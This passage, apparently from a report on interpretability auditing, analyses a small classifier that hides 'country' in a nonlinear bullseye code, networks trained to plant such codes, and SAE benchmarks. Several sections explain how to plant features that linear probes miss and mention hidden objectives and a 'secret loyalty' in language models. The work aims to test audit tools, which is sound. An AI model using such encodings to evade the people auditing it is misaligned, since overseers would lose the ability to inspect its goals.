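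For a nonlinear encoding, the builder could make the training swaps in the coordinates of a fixed alignment map, such as polar coordinates for a ring code. Training would then reward the network when replacing only the radius changes the answer as the algorithm predicts and replacing only the angle does not change the answer.

Even this determines only what the later layers use. The angle might still correlate with the variable, which would let a linear probe succeed, and an unmatched head might write a linear copy of the variable that no later layer reads. The builder therefore also needs a loss that pulls the activations towards the chosen shape, and has to probe the whole residual stream at that layer as well as the matched component.

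## A small text classifier with one feature stored nonlinearly

The InterpBench models come with a record of where each variable is, but not of how the network encodes it there. In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, released a much smaller network as a puzzle about exactly that: the text classifier that stores seven of its eight features linearly at one layer and one differently. The first task was to find the odd feature. The second was to describe the geometric structure that the network uses for it, and to show the analysis behind the answer. (A third task, to train a network with a stranger encoding, produced further test models.)

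About 150 people sent in correct answers, and several published their work. The feature stored nonlinearly is "country", which says whether the text mentions a country. One write-up describes its encoding as a band on the "food" axis, another as an exclusive-or with "food", and a third as a bullseye in a plane. The three descriptions are consistent, and the bullseye is the most complete.

### From a sentence to eight answers

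The network uses MiniLM, a pretrained encoder with frozen weights, to turn a text into a vector of 384 numbers. A five-layer multilayer perceptron then turns this vector into eight separate probabilities, one each for "number", "question", "color", "food", "sentiment", "country", "person" and "body part". Its first four layers each end in a ReLU. A text can have several features at once. For example, "Did Anna like the red soup in Peru?" is a question that contains a person, a color, a food and a country. The network gets each feature right more than 95% of the time.

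This layer, called layer L in the puzzle, has 64 neurons. Solvers number it differently in their write-ups, partly because some count from zero. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a*, by a solver who received an honourable mention, identifies it as the output of the third ReLU, which makes it the third of four hidden layers.

Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, because this network has no residual stream to carry information past a layer. The final prediction for "country" is right 96.4% of the time, so the 64 numbers at layer L must contain the feature in some form.

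### The feature that linear probes lose

At layer L, one solver's linear probe for "country" had an AUC of 0.487, compared with 0.987 for a small neural network probe. On the other seven features, both probes scored at least 0.995. Another solver trained a single linear layer to predict all eight features ten times, with different random starts. Accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 for seven features and about 0.445 for "country".

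A third write-up followed "country" from layer to layer:

| Hidden layer | Accuracy of a linear probe for "country" |
|---|---|
| Second | 0.99 |
| Third (layer L) | 0.43 |
| Fourth | 0.96 |

A neural network probe at layer L reached 0.96, so the information had not gone anywhere.

The probe's accuracy of 0.43 is more likely an accident of the threshold than evidence of a real signal with its direction reversed. When texts with and without the feature have the same average activation, a fitted linear probe gives nearly the same score to every text, so a tiny shift in the threshold can put a whole cluster of texts on the wrong side. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 0.487, close to guessing.

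The dip in the linear probe's score at the third layer is a useful clue. The fourth layer computes everything from the third layer's output, so a feature that a linear probe can read at the second and fourth layers must also be present at the third, even if the probe scores poorly there. An auditor of a network like this one could notice this mismatch without training a nonlinear probe.

### Simple explanations first

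The solver who compared the two probes then tested explanations for the linear probe's failure, starting with the easiest to check. "Country" might have been a combination of two other labels, for instance present exactly when a text has either a food or a person but not both. The solver compared "country" with the AND, the OR and the exclusive-or of all 21 pairs of the other seven features. The best of these 63 candidates agreed with "country" on 51.2% of texts, which is no better than chance. This doesn't rule out combinations of three or more labels, but there was little reason to expect one, because a text can mention a country whatever else it contains.

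Perhaps, then, the texts that mention a country cluster around a single point. The solver assigned each activation to the class whose average was nearer, and was right 49.5% of the time. The solver concluded that these texts have no common centre, but that does not follow. Comparing an activation's distances to two fixed points is a linear rule, because the squared terms cancel:

‖a − m₁‖² − ‖a − m₀‖² = −2(m₁ − m₀)·a + constant

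If the averages m₁ and m₀ nearly coincide, the rule fails for the same reason that a linear probe does. This happens, for example, when one group of points forms a disc and the other forms a ring around it, because the two have the same centre.

Ranking the texts by the overall length of their activations did better, with an AUC of 0.79. Texts that mention a country have shorter activations on average. So distance from a centre carries part of the signal, but not equally in every direction.

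### The quadratic probe and its eigenvalues

A quadratic probe can learn which directions matter. It gives each activation x the score

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

where A is a symmetric table of weights, one for each product of two activation values. The solver first reduced the activations to their eight principal components, the directions along which they spread out most, which cuts the number of products from 2,080 to 36. The AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.973. Two components gave 0.86, and about twelve gave 0.99.

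To see what shape the probe had learned, the solver rewrote its quadratic part as a sum of squares:

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + … + λ₈(q₈·x)²

The vectors q₁ to q₈ are axes at right angles to one another, and the numbers λ₁ to λ₈ are the eigenvalues of A. A negative eigenvalue means that the score for "country" falls as the activation moves away from zero along that axis, in either direction. The eigenvalues were

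−8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07, +0.70

The first of the eight is more than three times the size of the second, whereas all eight would be equal if the probe measured plain distance from a centre. The squared projection on q₁ alone has an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for all eight axes together.

The solver then compared q₁ with the directions of the linear probes for the other features. Its cosine similarity with the "food" direction was 0.87, and no other feature exceeded 0.4 in size. So the solver squared the output of the "food" direction itself:

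(w_food·x)²

This one number predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. An auditor with a linear probe for "food" can use the same probe to read "country" by looking at how far each score is from zero instead of at its sign.

A correlation between the food and country labels can't explain the result. Of the 1,500 texts in the solver's sample, 365 mentioned both a food and a country, 386 only a food, 381 only a country and 368 neither, so knowing whether a text mentions food barely helps predict whether it mentions a country.

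Most of the information about "country" lies on the "food" axis, and the other write-ups help to explain the rest. The solver concluded that all of the information lies on that axis, but the scores don't quite support this, since twelve components reached 0.99.

### A band and an exclusive-or

An idealised version of the "food" axis shows how the first two descriptions are related. It uses the positions from the trigger example, with "food" replacing the language and "country" replacing the trigger.

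| Text mentions | Position on the axis | Distance from zero | Higher than texts with the same "food" label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | +1 | 1 | yes |
| Food and a country | +0.2 | 0.2 | no |
| A country only | −0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| Neither | −1 | 1 | no |

Texts that mention a country fall in a band around zero in the distance column. "Country" is also the exclusive-or of the "food" label and the last column, so a text mentions a country exactly when those two values differ.

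The last column explains how "country" can fail to match any combination of the other labels and still need to be read together with "food". The inputs to the exclusive-or are the "food" label and an unlabelled position inside the network. That position is high exactly when one of "food" and "country" is present without the other, so it can't be worked out from the other seven labels. The search over 63 combinations tested only for relations among the labels, so it could not detect this one, which depends on how the network arranges its activations.

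The team that described the exclusive-or tested their description by reversing the encoding. Among texts that mention food, they found the axis along which texts with and without a country differ. They projected every activation onto this axis and multiplied the result by +1 for texts with food and −1 for texts without. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 0.43 to 0.93. In the idealised table, multiplying the position by the sign of "food" gives the distance from zero. Squaring the projection also discards the sign, so the two solvers had found the same readout with different methods.

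Splitting the texts by a second feature made the trigger readable to linear probes, and the same method would have worked here. An auditor who knew the other seven features could split the texts by each one in turn and train a linear probe on each half, which would take fourteen probes. The two probes from the "food" split would have detected "country".

### The bullseye

The solver who found the bullseye wanted to plot it, but a plot of the two main principal components showed only a shapeless blob, because the other seven features create most of the spread. The solver then trained a neural network probe that linearly projected the 64 numbers down to k numbers and predicted "country" from those alone. With k = 2, the probe was right 97.3% of the time, about the same as a probe that used all 64 neurons (96.7%). After correcting for the skew that training had introduced, the solver plotted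 the two numbers and saw texts with a country in four small clusters near the centre and the other texts farther out.

In this plane, the angle and the radius encode different features. A probe given only an activation's direction could predict "food" with 98.3% accuracy and "sentiment" with 98.0%, but "country" with only 46.3%. In this ring code, the angle encodes both "food" and "sentiment", which probably explains the four clusters.

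High accuracy on one axis doesn't show whether the encoding is a band or a bullseye, because a bullseye projected onto a line also looks like a band. When the solver reduced k to 1, accuracy fell only to 94.7%. In the ring code with radii of 0.2 and 1, projecting onto any line through the centre puts the whole inner ring between −0.2 and +0.2, along with only 13% of the outer ring, so a rule that predicts "country" inside that interval would be right 94% of the time.

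The network's predictions can distinguish a pure band from a closed region. The solver moved activations to many positions across the plane, left the other 62 dimensions unchanged, and recorded what the network predicted. It predicted "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" everywhere outside. A pure band would have produced a strip without ends.

The quadratic probe's results had already provided a hint of this. Its two largest eigenvalues are both negative, so its score falls in every direction within the plane of q₁ and q₂, with elliptical contours. If we take the eigenvalues at face value, these ellipses are about 1.8 times as long as they are wide (√(8.47/2.58)), and they are narrowest along the axis that nearly coincides with "food". Distance along that axis therefore affects the score most, which is why the band is such a good approximation.

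### Moving activations inward and outward

A probe can find a pattern that the network doesn't use, so the solver also edited activations and checked whether this affected the network's answers. In the main test, the solver changed only an activation's distance from the centre of the bullseye and kept its direction in the plane and the other 62 dimensions the same.

| Edit | Share of "country" answers that flipped |
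|---|---|
| Texts without a country, moved inward | 82.1% |
| Texts with a country, moved outward | 99.2% |

The answers for the other seven features changed in only 0.6 to 1.2% of cases. The shape of the boundary may explain the lower figure for inward moves. The solver measured distance as if the region were a circle, so an activation moved to a small radius along the narrow side of the ellipse could still be outside the ellipse.

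These edits, like the rescaling in the trigger example, have the same effect on both sides of the centre. Adding a fixed steering vector would affect the two sides differently.

The solver also replaced every text's position in the plane with the average position, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Accuracy on "country" dropped to 50.1%. If layer L had held a second usable copy of the feature outside the plane, the network could have kept answering correctly.

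None of the other features lost more than about two percentage points. This is surprising because the flattened plane had contained enough information to predict "food" and "sentiment" with 98% accuracy. The network must therefore also store those two features outside the plane. "Country" depends on an axis it shares with "food", but the network can predict "food" almost as well without that axis.

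The probe might have picked a plane from which "country" can be decoded but which differs slightly from the one the network uses. To find the network's own plane, the solver computed the gradient of the "country" output with respect to the 64 activations for each text. This gradient points in the direction that would change the output fastest. Across texts, 97.3% of the variation in these gradients lay in two dimensions. This calculation needs neither labels nor a probe, and its agreement with the bottleneck probe is good evidence that the code is two-dimensional.

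The solver scored the overlap between the two planes at 0.757, where 1 means identical and two random planes in 64 dimensions average about 0.18 (√(2/64)). That baseline may be too low, because most of the 64 neurons are silent at this layer. If both planes lay among the 11 active neurons, the average for random planes would be about 0.43 (√(2/11)). Other training runs of the same probe found worse planes, with overlaps down to about 0.33, and they also predicted "country" less well. Someone who trained only one probe could have found a plane that missed part of the structure.

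The exclusive-or team also ran a causal test, using distributed alignment search to isolate a single nonlinear coordinate at layer L. They found that replacing the coordinate's value flipped the network's answers. The radius test is easier to evaluate because its results include flip rates in both directions and a count of side effects.

### How a ReLU erased the linear copy

A linear probe reads "country" almost perfectly at the second hidden layer and fails at the third. Between the two layers, the network only takes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. The solver who found the bullseye probed the values between these two steps and found that a linear probe could still read "country" after the weighted sums.

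Nearly all of that linear signal was in 53 of the 64 neurons, and those 53 had negative values for almost every text. A linear probe on them alone was right 98.1% of the time, while a probe on the other 11 was right 47.6% of the time. Suppose one of the 53 has the value −0.5 when the text mentions a country and −1.5 when it doesn't. A threshold at −1 separates the two cases perfectly, but the ReLU turns both values into zero, so the neuron's output no longer shows whether the text mentions a country.

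The bullseye was also present before the ReLU, where classifying texts by their distance from its centre was 93.1% accurate, compared with 94.8% after the ReLU. Weighted sums can rotate or stretch an arrangement of points but can't bend a line into a ring, so the bullseye must already have existed at the second hidden layer, alongside the linear copy. A linear probe scored 0.99 at that layer, but this didn't reveal the bullseye. An auditor who finds a feature stored linearly therefore can't assume that the network has no nonlinear copy, or that later layers will use the linear one.

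The fourth hidden layer turns the radius back into a linear signal. The solver looked at the layer's 16 most important neurons for "country". Each neuron in effect divides the plane with a line. Its activation is zero on the inner side and increases with distance from the line on the outer side. The outer sides face in different directions, so together the lines surround the centre.

An even arrangement of such neurons shows why this works. Let the neuron facing direction φ compute

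max(0, R·cos(θ − φ) − 0.5)

for a point at radius R and angle θ. A point on the inner ring, with R = 0.2, never crosses any of the lines, so all 16 neurons output zero. For a point on the outer ring, with R = 1, a few neurons are active, and their outputs add up to between 1.72 and 1.77 whatever the angle. The sum depends almost entirely on the radius, and a single threshold on it separates the classes. In the actual network the lines are spaced unevenly, which is why the boundary is an ellipse instead of a circle.

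The silent neurons also explain why the quadratic probe's AUC leveled off at about twelve principal components. If only 11 neurons vary much at layer L, about twelve components should capture nearly all the variation there.

Nothing suggests that this network is short of space. It leaves 53 of its 64 neurons unused at layer L, discards a linear copy of "country" that it had already computed, and stores "food" a second time outside the plane. These facts count against the explanation for the code given by the solver who found the band, which was that a network shares an axis to save space when it runs short of directions.

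Deliberate shaping is a better explanation. The solver who found the bullseye suspected that training had included pressure against a linear readout at this layer, though BlueDot's description of the puzzle doesn't say how the network was trained. Before applying any such pressure, *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a* trained similar classifiers on the prediction task alone, with three neurons at the same layer confined to a sphere or a helix. A linear probe on that layer read "country" with an AUC above 0.999. The puzzle network therefore shows that a trained network can use a bullseye, but it isn't evidence that training produces one without deliberate shaping.

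### What the solvers knew in advance

The solvers were given most of what an auditor would have to discover. They knew which layer to study and that exactly one of eight named features was unusual there. They also had labelled texts for all eight, so they could train probes, colour their plots and test every combination of labels. In the principal component plots, the difference between the classes became visible only once the points were coloured by "country". An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no labels for it and may not have thought of the right concept.

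The gradient analysis needs no labels, but the network must have a direct output for the feature, as this one does for "country". A language model with a secret loyalty has no such output, so an auditor would first have to find some behaviour that depends on the loyalty.

The number of correct answers can't be used as a detection rate, because BlueDot published the names of people who solved the puzzle but not how many tried and failed. The puzzle also had no version in which all eight features were linear, so it can't measure false alarms.

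The model's small size also helped. Very few neurons at layer L were active, so a quadratic probe could succeed with only eight components, which give it 36 products to weight. In a language model with thousands of active dimensions, the highest-variance components might contain no information about the feature.

The difference in architecture may matter more than the difference in size. In this network, a single ReLU could erase the linear copy of "country" because layer L passes on only its own output. In a transformer, a linear copy that an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. To plant a similar blind spot in a transformer, a builder would have to keep the linear copy out of the residual stream or train a layer to remove it.

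## Training a network to store a feature in a chosen shape

For the puzzle's third task, BlueDot asked entrants to train a network that stores "country", or some other feature, in a more interesting way than BlueDot's own network did. Entrants had to define "more interesting" and defend their definition. The task produced networks whose builders knew what they had planted and published their checks. The entries below all use the same frozen encoder as the puzzle network, followed by a similar small classifier.

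| Encoding | Feature | Where | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere shell | country | 3 neurons at layer L | on an inner sphere | on an outer sphere |
| Helix tube | country | 3 neurons at layer L | close to a spiral line | farther from the line |
| Ring | positive sentiment | 2 dimensions of the change from layer L to the next layer | on a circle | at its centre |
| Lockers | country | 8 neurons at layer L | one neuron high, its partner low | the reverse |
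| Two lobes | country | 2 reserved dimensions at layer L | in two separate clumps | between the clumps |

In the sphere and the helix, texts with and without a country both cover the whole shape, so only the distance from the centre or the spiral line carries the feature. If texts with a country had gathered at a sphere's north pole and the others at its south pole, a linear probe could have read the feature easily. The solver who built these two networks found that the later layers could reliably read a helix with one turn, but not one with three.

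The solver who had found the band in the puzzle network reserved two dimensions for "country" and trained a new network with a pressure against linear readout. During training, the texts with a country formed two lobes, a shape nobody had specified. The texts without a country lie between them, so the arrangement is a band code with the classes exchanged. On the two reserved dimensions, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.519 and a neural network probe had 0.974. The network's accuracy was at least 94.9% on every feature.

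The same solver then tried to prescribe two discs. Instead, the texts with a country merged into a single cloud, and the linear probe's AUC rose to 0.650. The solver concluded that a builder can suggest a geometry but not impose one. That is too strong as a general rule, because the sphere's builder did impose one, although it took several stages of training and the network didn't form the sphere in most of them.

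### A sphere that the network ignored

After each stage, the sphere's builder measured how well a fixed formula for the distance from the centre predicts "country" from the three reserved neurons, and how well a linear probe reads "country" from all 64 neurons. For a third measurement, the builder set the three reserved neurons to values typical of a text with a country, then to values typical of a text without one, and kept the other 61 neurons unchanged. The difference between the two resulting logits (the numbers that the network converts into its probability for "country") shows how much the network depends on the sphere.

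| Stage of training | AUC of the distance formula | AUC of a linear probe | Difference in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons confined to the shape | 0.202 | 0.9996 | 0.019 |
| Texts spread over the whole shape | 0.559 | 0.9993 | 0.021 |
| Each class at its own radius | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.019 |
| Later layers trained to depend on the sphere, with pressure against a linear readout | 0.9997 | 0.574 | 3.08 |

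By the third stage, the sphere was in place and almost perfectly readable, but it had almost no effect on the answer. Its logit difference was 0.019, which moves a probability of 50% to about 50.5%. By the last stage, the difference was 3.08, enough to move a probability from 18% to 82%. The helix's logit difference also rose, from 0.039 to 1.90.

The network could work without the sphere because the other 61 neurons at the third stage still contained a linear copy of "country", which a linear probe could read with an AUC of 0.9998. The later layers already got the right answers from that copy, so training on correct answers created no pressure to use the sphere.

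The same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses also appears in models without planted features, such as Darade and Thorat's base-conversion models. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count from the final layer's object tokens, even though those tokens had no influence on the answer. The middle layers' object tokens did influence the answer, but the probe could read the count from them only weakly. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the SAE features a probe relies on did not drive the model's choice between "true" and "false".

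If a tool misses a planted shape that the model does not use, the builder will wrongly record a failure, even though the tool has overlooked nothing that affects the model's behaviour.

The sphere's builder added one more stage, aimed at the copy in the other 61 neurons, and then tested the finished networks by editing the three reserved values. In the sphere network, swapping these values between texts with and without a country moved the "country" logit 92 times as much as the average logit of the other features. In the helix network, the ratio was 128. When the solver set the three values to zero for every text, the network's own AUC for "country" fell to 0.532 with the sphere and 0.565 with the helix.

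Planting the encoding made the sphere network less accurate on the other features, although the solver judged that the finished networks had kept their performance. The sphere network's average AUC over all eight features fell from 0.9975 at the first stage to 0.9674. Its AUC for "country" was 0.9996, so the other seven features must have averaged about 0.963. This means that the network ranked about 3.7% of text pairs wrongly on those seven, up from 0.3%.

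### Linear copies that stay behind

The team that had described the puzzle's encoding as an exclusive-or planted sentiment in a ring. They stored it in the change between two layers,

v = h₃ − h₂

where h₂ is the activation at layer L and h₃ the activation at the next layer. In two reserved dimensions of v, positive texts lie about 0.87 from the centre and negative texts about 0.02. The team made the angle independent of every label, so splitting the texts by another feature doesn't help a linear probe, as it would have in the puzzle network. The network reads sentiment from the radius and is right more than 90% of the time.

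A linear probe on the two reserved dimensions scored 0.32, which looks worse than guessing. This is probably due to where the threshold happened to fall, as with the 0.43 for "country" in the puzzle network. A line just on the wrong side of the centre misclassifies every negative text and half of the positive ones, which gives an accuracy of 0.25 when the classes are equally common.

The encoding was invisible to linear tools only in the two reserved dimensions, although the team described it as invisible at every step of the computation. Linear probes could read sentiment from every hidden layer and from the full 64-number change between the layers, so an auditor who probed this network in the usual way would find sentiment immediately.

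The team also tried to put the ring inside layer L. Decoding sentiment from the radius scored 0.98, but a linear probe on the whole layer still scored 0.93, despite strong pressure to remove the linear copy. Increasing this pressure destroyed the other information in the layer. The team attributes this to the network storing sentiment redundantly across many neurons.

A copy of the feature can be easy to read from many neurons together even when each contributes little. Suppose 62 neurons have normally distributed values with independent noise, and each neuron's averages for positive and negative texts differ by 0.375 standard deviations. A threshold on any one neuron is right 57% of the time, which a builder could easily dismiss, but a threshold on their sum is right 93% of the time. The equal-means theorem in *LEACE* implies that the copy is gone only when the two averages match in every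 neuron.

Some networks store the feature without a strong linear copy. A linear probe on the whole layer had an AUC of 0.620 in the finished sphere network and 0.599 in the finished helix network, and it did no better than guessing in the puzzle network. These three networks hide "country", while the ring network hides sentiment. Their builders also trained them differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the weaker linear copy.

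Removing the linear copy of a feature can leave a nonlinear one. Early versions of the locker network learned the intended code but also stored "country" nonlinearly in the other neurons, and the solver had to train against those copies too. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar leftover in models of atomic structures. After the researchers removed all the information about a material's composition that a linear fit could find, linear regression could no longer predict the average atomic mass (R² of about zero), but gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method, recovered it from the same activations with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95. The paper treats this as a reason to distrust nonlinear probes, but they are useful for checking a planted model because its later layers are also nonlinear and might use whatever the trees can find.

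### A lookup that reduces to one product

In the locker code, three features, "question", "number" and "color", form an address with eight possible values, and each address selects one of eight neurons to store a fourth feature, "country". The selected neuron stores whether the text mentions a country, its partner stores the opposite, and the other six stay neutral. The network may therefore store this fact in different neurons for two texts that both mention a country, so an auditor has no fixed place to look for it.

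The network uses this code, according to the solver's checks. The selected neuron held the right answer for 99.0% of test texts, and rewriting the selected pair flipped the network's prediction 94.5% of the time. A linear probe on all 64 neurons scored only 0.636, but a quadratic probe scored about 0.99 on "country".

This is surprising at first, since checking a three-part address and then reading a value seems to require multiplying four numbers together. The partner neurons allow a shortcut. Eight neurons make four pairs, so two addresses have to share each pair. Suppose those two addresses always differ in "question", with neuron A selected for questions and neuron B for other texts. Measured from the neutral value, a selected pair then looks like this:

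| Text | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, country | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Question, no country | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Not a question, country | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Not a question, no country | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The difference A − B averages zero both with and without a country, so a linear probe gets nothing from it. But if q is +1 for questions and −1 for other texts, q·(A − B) is +2 with a country and −2 without. The unselected pairs contribute zero, so there is no need to know which pair the address selects:

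country score = q · [(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) + (A₃ − B₃) + (A₄ − B₄)]

The lookup is now an exclusive-or code whose other feature is "question", so a linear probe trained only on questions would read it. If different pairs of addresses differ in different features, the readout is a sum of several such products, which is still quadratic.

The shortcut might also explain a flaw the solver reported. Rewriting a pair that the address did not select should have no effect, but it flipped the prediction 28.7% of the time. A network that adds up all four pairs instead of looking up the right one would make such mistakes.

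A quadratic probe can also read the sphere, the ring and the two lobes, which are variants of the ring and band codes. Only the helix has no exact quadratic formula, because its centre line bends as it rises. A quadratic probe might still approximate one turn of the helix well.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a reason to rank probes by polynomial degree. Under mild conditions, if the final linear layers of two networks produce identical scores, the networks' last activations can differ only by an affine transformation (a linear transformation plus a shift). A family of probes should therefore be able to express the same readout for either network. Lee and Kondor proved that, if the readout is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the only families that can do this with a finite number of weights are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes have degree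 1 and quadratic probes have degree 2, so a builder can describe a planted code by the lowest degree of probe that can read it.

A code that quadratic probes cannot read is easy to design. Six points are spaced evenly around a circle, and the feature is present at every other one. Any quadratic function has the same total over the three "present" points as over the three "absent" ones, so no threshold on it can separate them. The cubic function cos 3θ = 4x³ − 3x, where x = cos θ, can separate them because it is +1 at one set of points and −1 at the other. Lee and Kondor tested this pattern with 2N points for every N from 2 to 8. Probes of degree N − 1 did no better than guessing, while probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995. As the three-turn helix showed, designing such a code does not guarantee that a network's later layers can learn to use it.

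An auditor can also restrict a quadratic probe to a single product of two weighted sums, plus linear terms. This is enough for the locker formula above and requires far fewer weights than a full quadratic probe. Lee and Kondor tested such a probe on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using scores from linear probes on the language model Pythia-410M. The single-product probe had an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.872 for a full quadratic probe and 0.755 for a linear readout. The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data.

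### Acceptance tests for a planted encoding

A builder can turn these failures into tests that a model has to pass before anyone uses it to judge an audit tool.

| Test | What the builder checks | A model that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy kept | The network predicts each feature about as well as an ordinarily trained twin | The finished sphere, partly: seven features lost accuracy |
| Intended readout works | A formula fixed before training reads the feature on new inputs | The sphere at its first stage (AUC 0.202) |
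| Linear readout fails | A linear probe on the whole layer does no better than guessing | The ring inside layer L (0.93) |
| No second copy | Probes of a stated degree find nothing outside the planted dimensions | The early locker networks |
| Edits change the output | Replacing the code changes the planted feature's prediction in both directions and little else | The sphere at its third stage (logit difference 0.019) |

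The intended readout can succeed even if the network has learned only part of the shape. The sphere's builder also measured how evenly the texts covered each shape, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The finished sphere scored 0.9997 and the finished helix 0.779, so the texts are more concentrated on some stretches of the helix than on others. A builder who reports a tool's score on a helix should also report the helix's evenness score.

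The linear probe has to be trained from scratch after the network is finished. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), a classifier trained against the network ended with 49.0% accuracy, which made the information appear to be gone. A new classifier with the same design and data reached 56.0%. The builder also has to test the probe on new inputs, since equal class means guarantee a useless probe only on the data where the means are equal. Because even an average over subgroups can hide one where the probe does well, He and colleagues recommend checking every subgroup separately. For the locker code, this means training linear probes within each of the eight addresses.

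"No better than guessing" also needs a numerical threshold. With 750 held-out texts of each kind, the AUC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.015. The puzzle network's AUC of 0.487 is within one standard error of 0.5, while the finished sphere's 0.620 would be eight standard errors above it.

Searching for a second copy of the feature takes more data because the probes are more flexible than linear ones. In the 72 settings in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that had 300 examples each, linear probes made 69 statistically calibrated detections, small neural networks made 53, and kernel classifiers made 46. A builder who gave a neural network probe only 300 texts could easily miss a second copy.

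The sphere, helix and locker networks have numerical results for nearly all of these tests. The first four rows of the table give AUCs for the sphere and the helix and accuracies for the lockers.

| Measurement on the finished network | Sphere | Helix | Lockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own prediction of "country" | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Intended readout | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Linear probe on the whole layer | 0.620 | 0.599 | 0.636 |
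| Probe on the neurons outside the code | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.666 (neural network) |
| Effect of replacing the code | logit moves by 3.50 | logit moves by 2.69 | 94.5% of predictions flip |

All three networks contain a weak trace of "country" outside the planted code. The later layers of the locker network seem not to use this trace, since setting all eight lockers to neutral reduced the network's accuracy on "country" to 50.3%. A linear audit tool that detects a faint signal for "country" in one of these networks is still correct, but a builder who had labelled the feature simply "nonlinear" would wrongly count the detection as a false alarm.

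## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features

The classifiers with a planted sphere, ring or helix have only eight features. That is too few to test an SAE fairly, because SAEs are meant to separate thousands of features that share a smaller number of dimensions. Researchers therefore often test SAEs on synthetic activations instead of a network's. They generate the activations from chosen feature directions, train an SAE on them, and compare its dictionary with those directions.

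With synthetic data, the researcher knows exactly which features are present in every activation, and how strongly. But no later layer uses these activations, so nobody can test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour.

### Five versions and three scores

An SAE applies a function g to weighted sums of an activation a to get latents z, then rebuilds the activation as Dz + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions. Versions differ mainly in g and in the penalty S(z) that training adds to the reconstruction error.

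Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, compared five versions:

- **Standard**: g is the ReLU function and S is the sum of the latents.
- **JumpReLU**: g also sets latents to zero if they fall below a learned threshold.
- **BatchTopK**: there is no penalty, and g keeps only the largest latents, k per activation on average.
- **Matryoshka**: training adds up the errors made with the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, which pushes general features into the earliest ones.
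- **Matching pursuit**: there is no encoder. The SAE finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this k times on what remains.

Matching pursuit closely resembles the peeling procedure used to read an onion representation, so an auditor who suspects such a representation might see it as the natural choice.

Three scores measure different kinds of success. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent's direction with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that fit best overall, and averages the size of their cosine similarities. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it:

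F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's activity that occurs when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. An auditor of an ordinary model can compute only explained variance, because precision and recall require knowing the true features.

### 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions

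The standard SynthSAEBench recipe has 16,384 features, each with its own random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is the sum of the active features' directions, multiplied by their strengths, plus a fixed offset:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

About 34 features are active at a time. Some are common and others very rare, as with words in a language. Many features are arranged in trees. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and never together with another breed. The feature directions necessarily overlap, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

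Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each. The best version, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974, with an AUC of 0.9999. The SAEs therefore made many mistakes even though the features could be read almost perfectly with weighted sums.

Researchers had already seen several of these mistakes in SAEs trained on language models. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstructions. SAEs that allowed more active latents missed fewer features but produced more false positives. Matching pursuit had the highest explained variance but low MCC and F1 scores.

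To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other SAEs' reconstructions got worse, while matching pursuit's got better even though its MCC and F1 fell. When directions overlap heavily, many wrong combinations add up to nearly the right activation. Matching pursuit is good at finding these combinations because it keeps adjusting its choice to fit whatever remains of the activation. An auditor who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error would therefore choose the matching pursuit SAE.

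The SAEs had only one latent for every four features, so perfect recovery was impossible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic, since SAEs for language models are probably also too small. Because the linear representation hypothesis holds in this data by construction, they attribute the shortfall to the SAEs and their training.

An SAE that has no latent for a planted band code might also have lacked one if the feature had been stored as a direction. A builder can attribute the missing latent to the encoding only after training the same kind of SAE on a version of the model that stores the feature linearly and finding a latent for it there.

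### Benchmarks that miss a broken SAE

Researchers mostly compare language model SAEs using a set of tests called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether these tests detect deliberately broken SAEs. Chanin shuffled the dictionary directions in one copy of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so every latent was active on the same texts as before but was paired with the wrong direction. Another copy had random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active.

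| Test | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing: classify texts from a few latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| The same with more datasets (sae-probes) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation: predict a latent's activity from a description of it | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation: disable one class's latents without harming other classes | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
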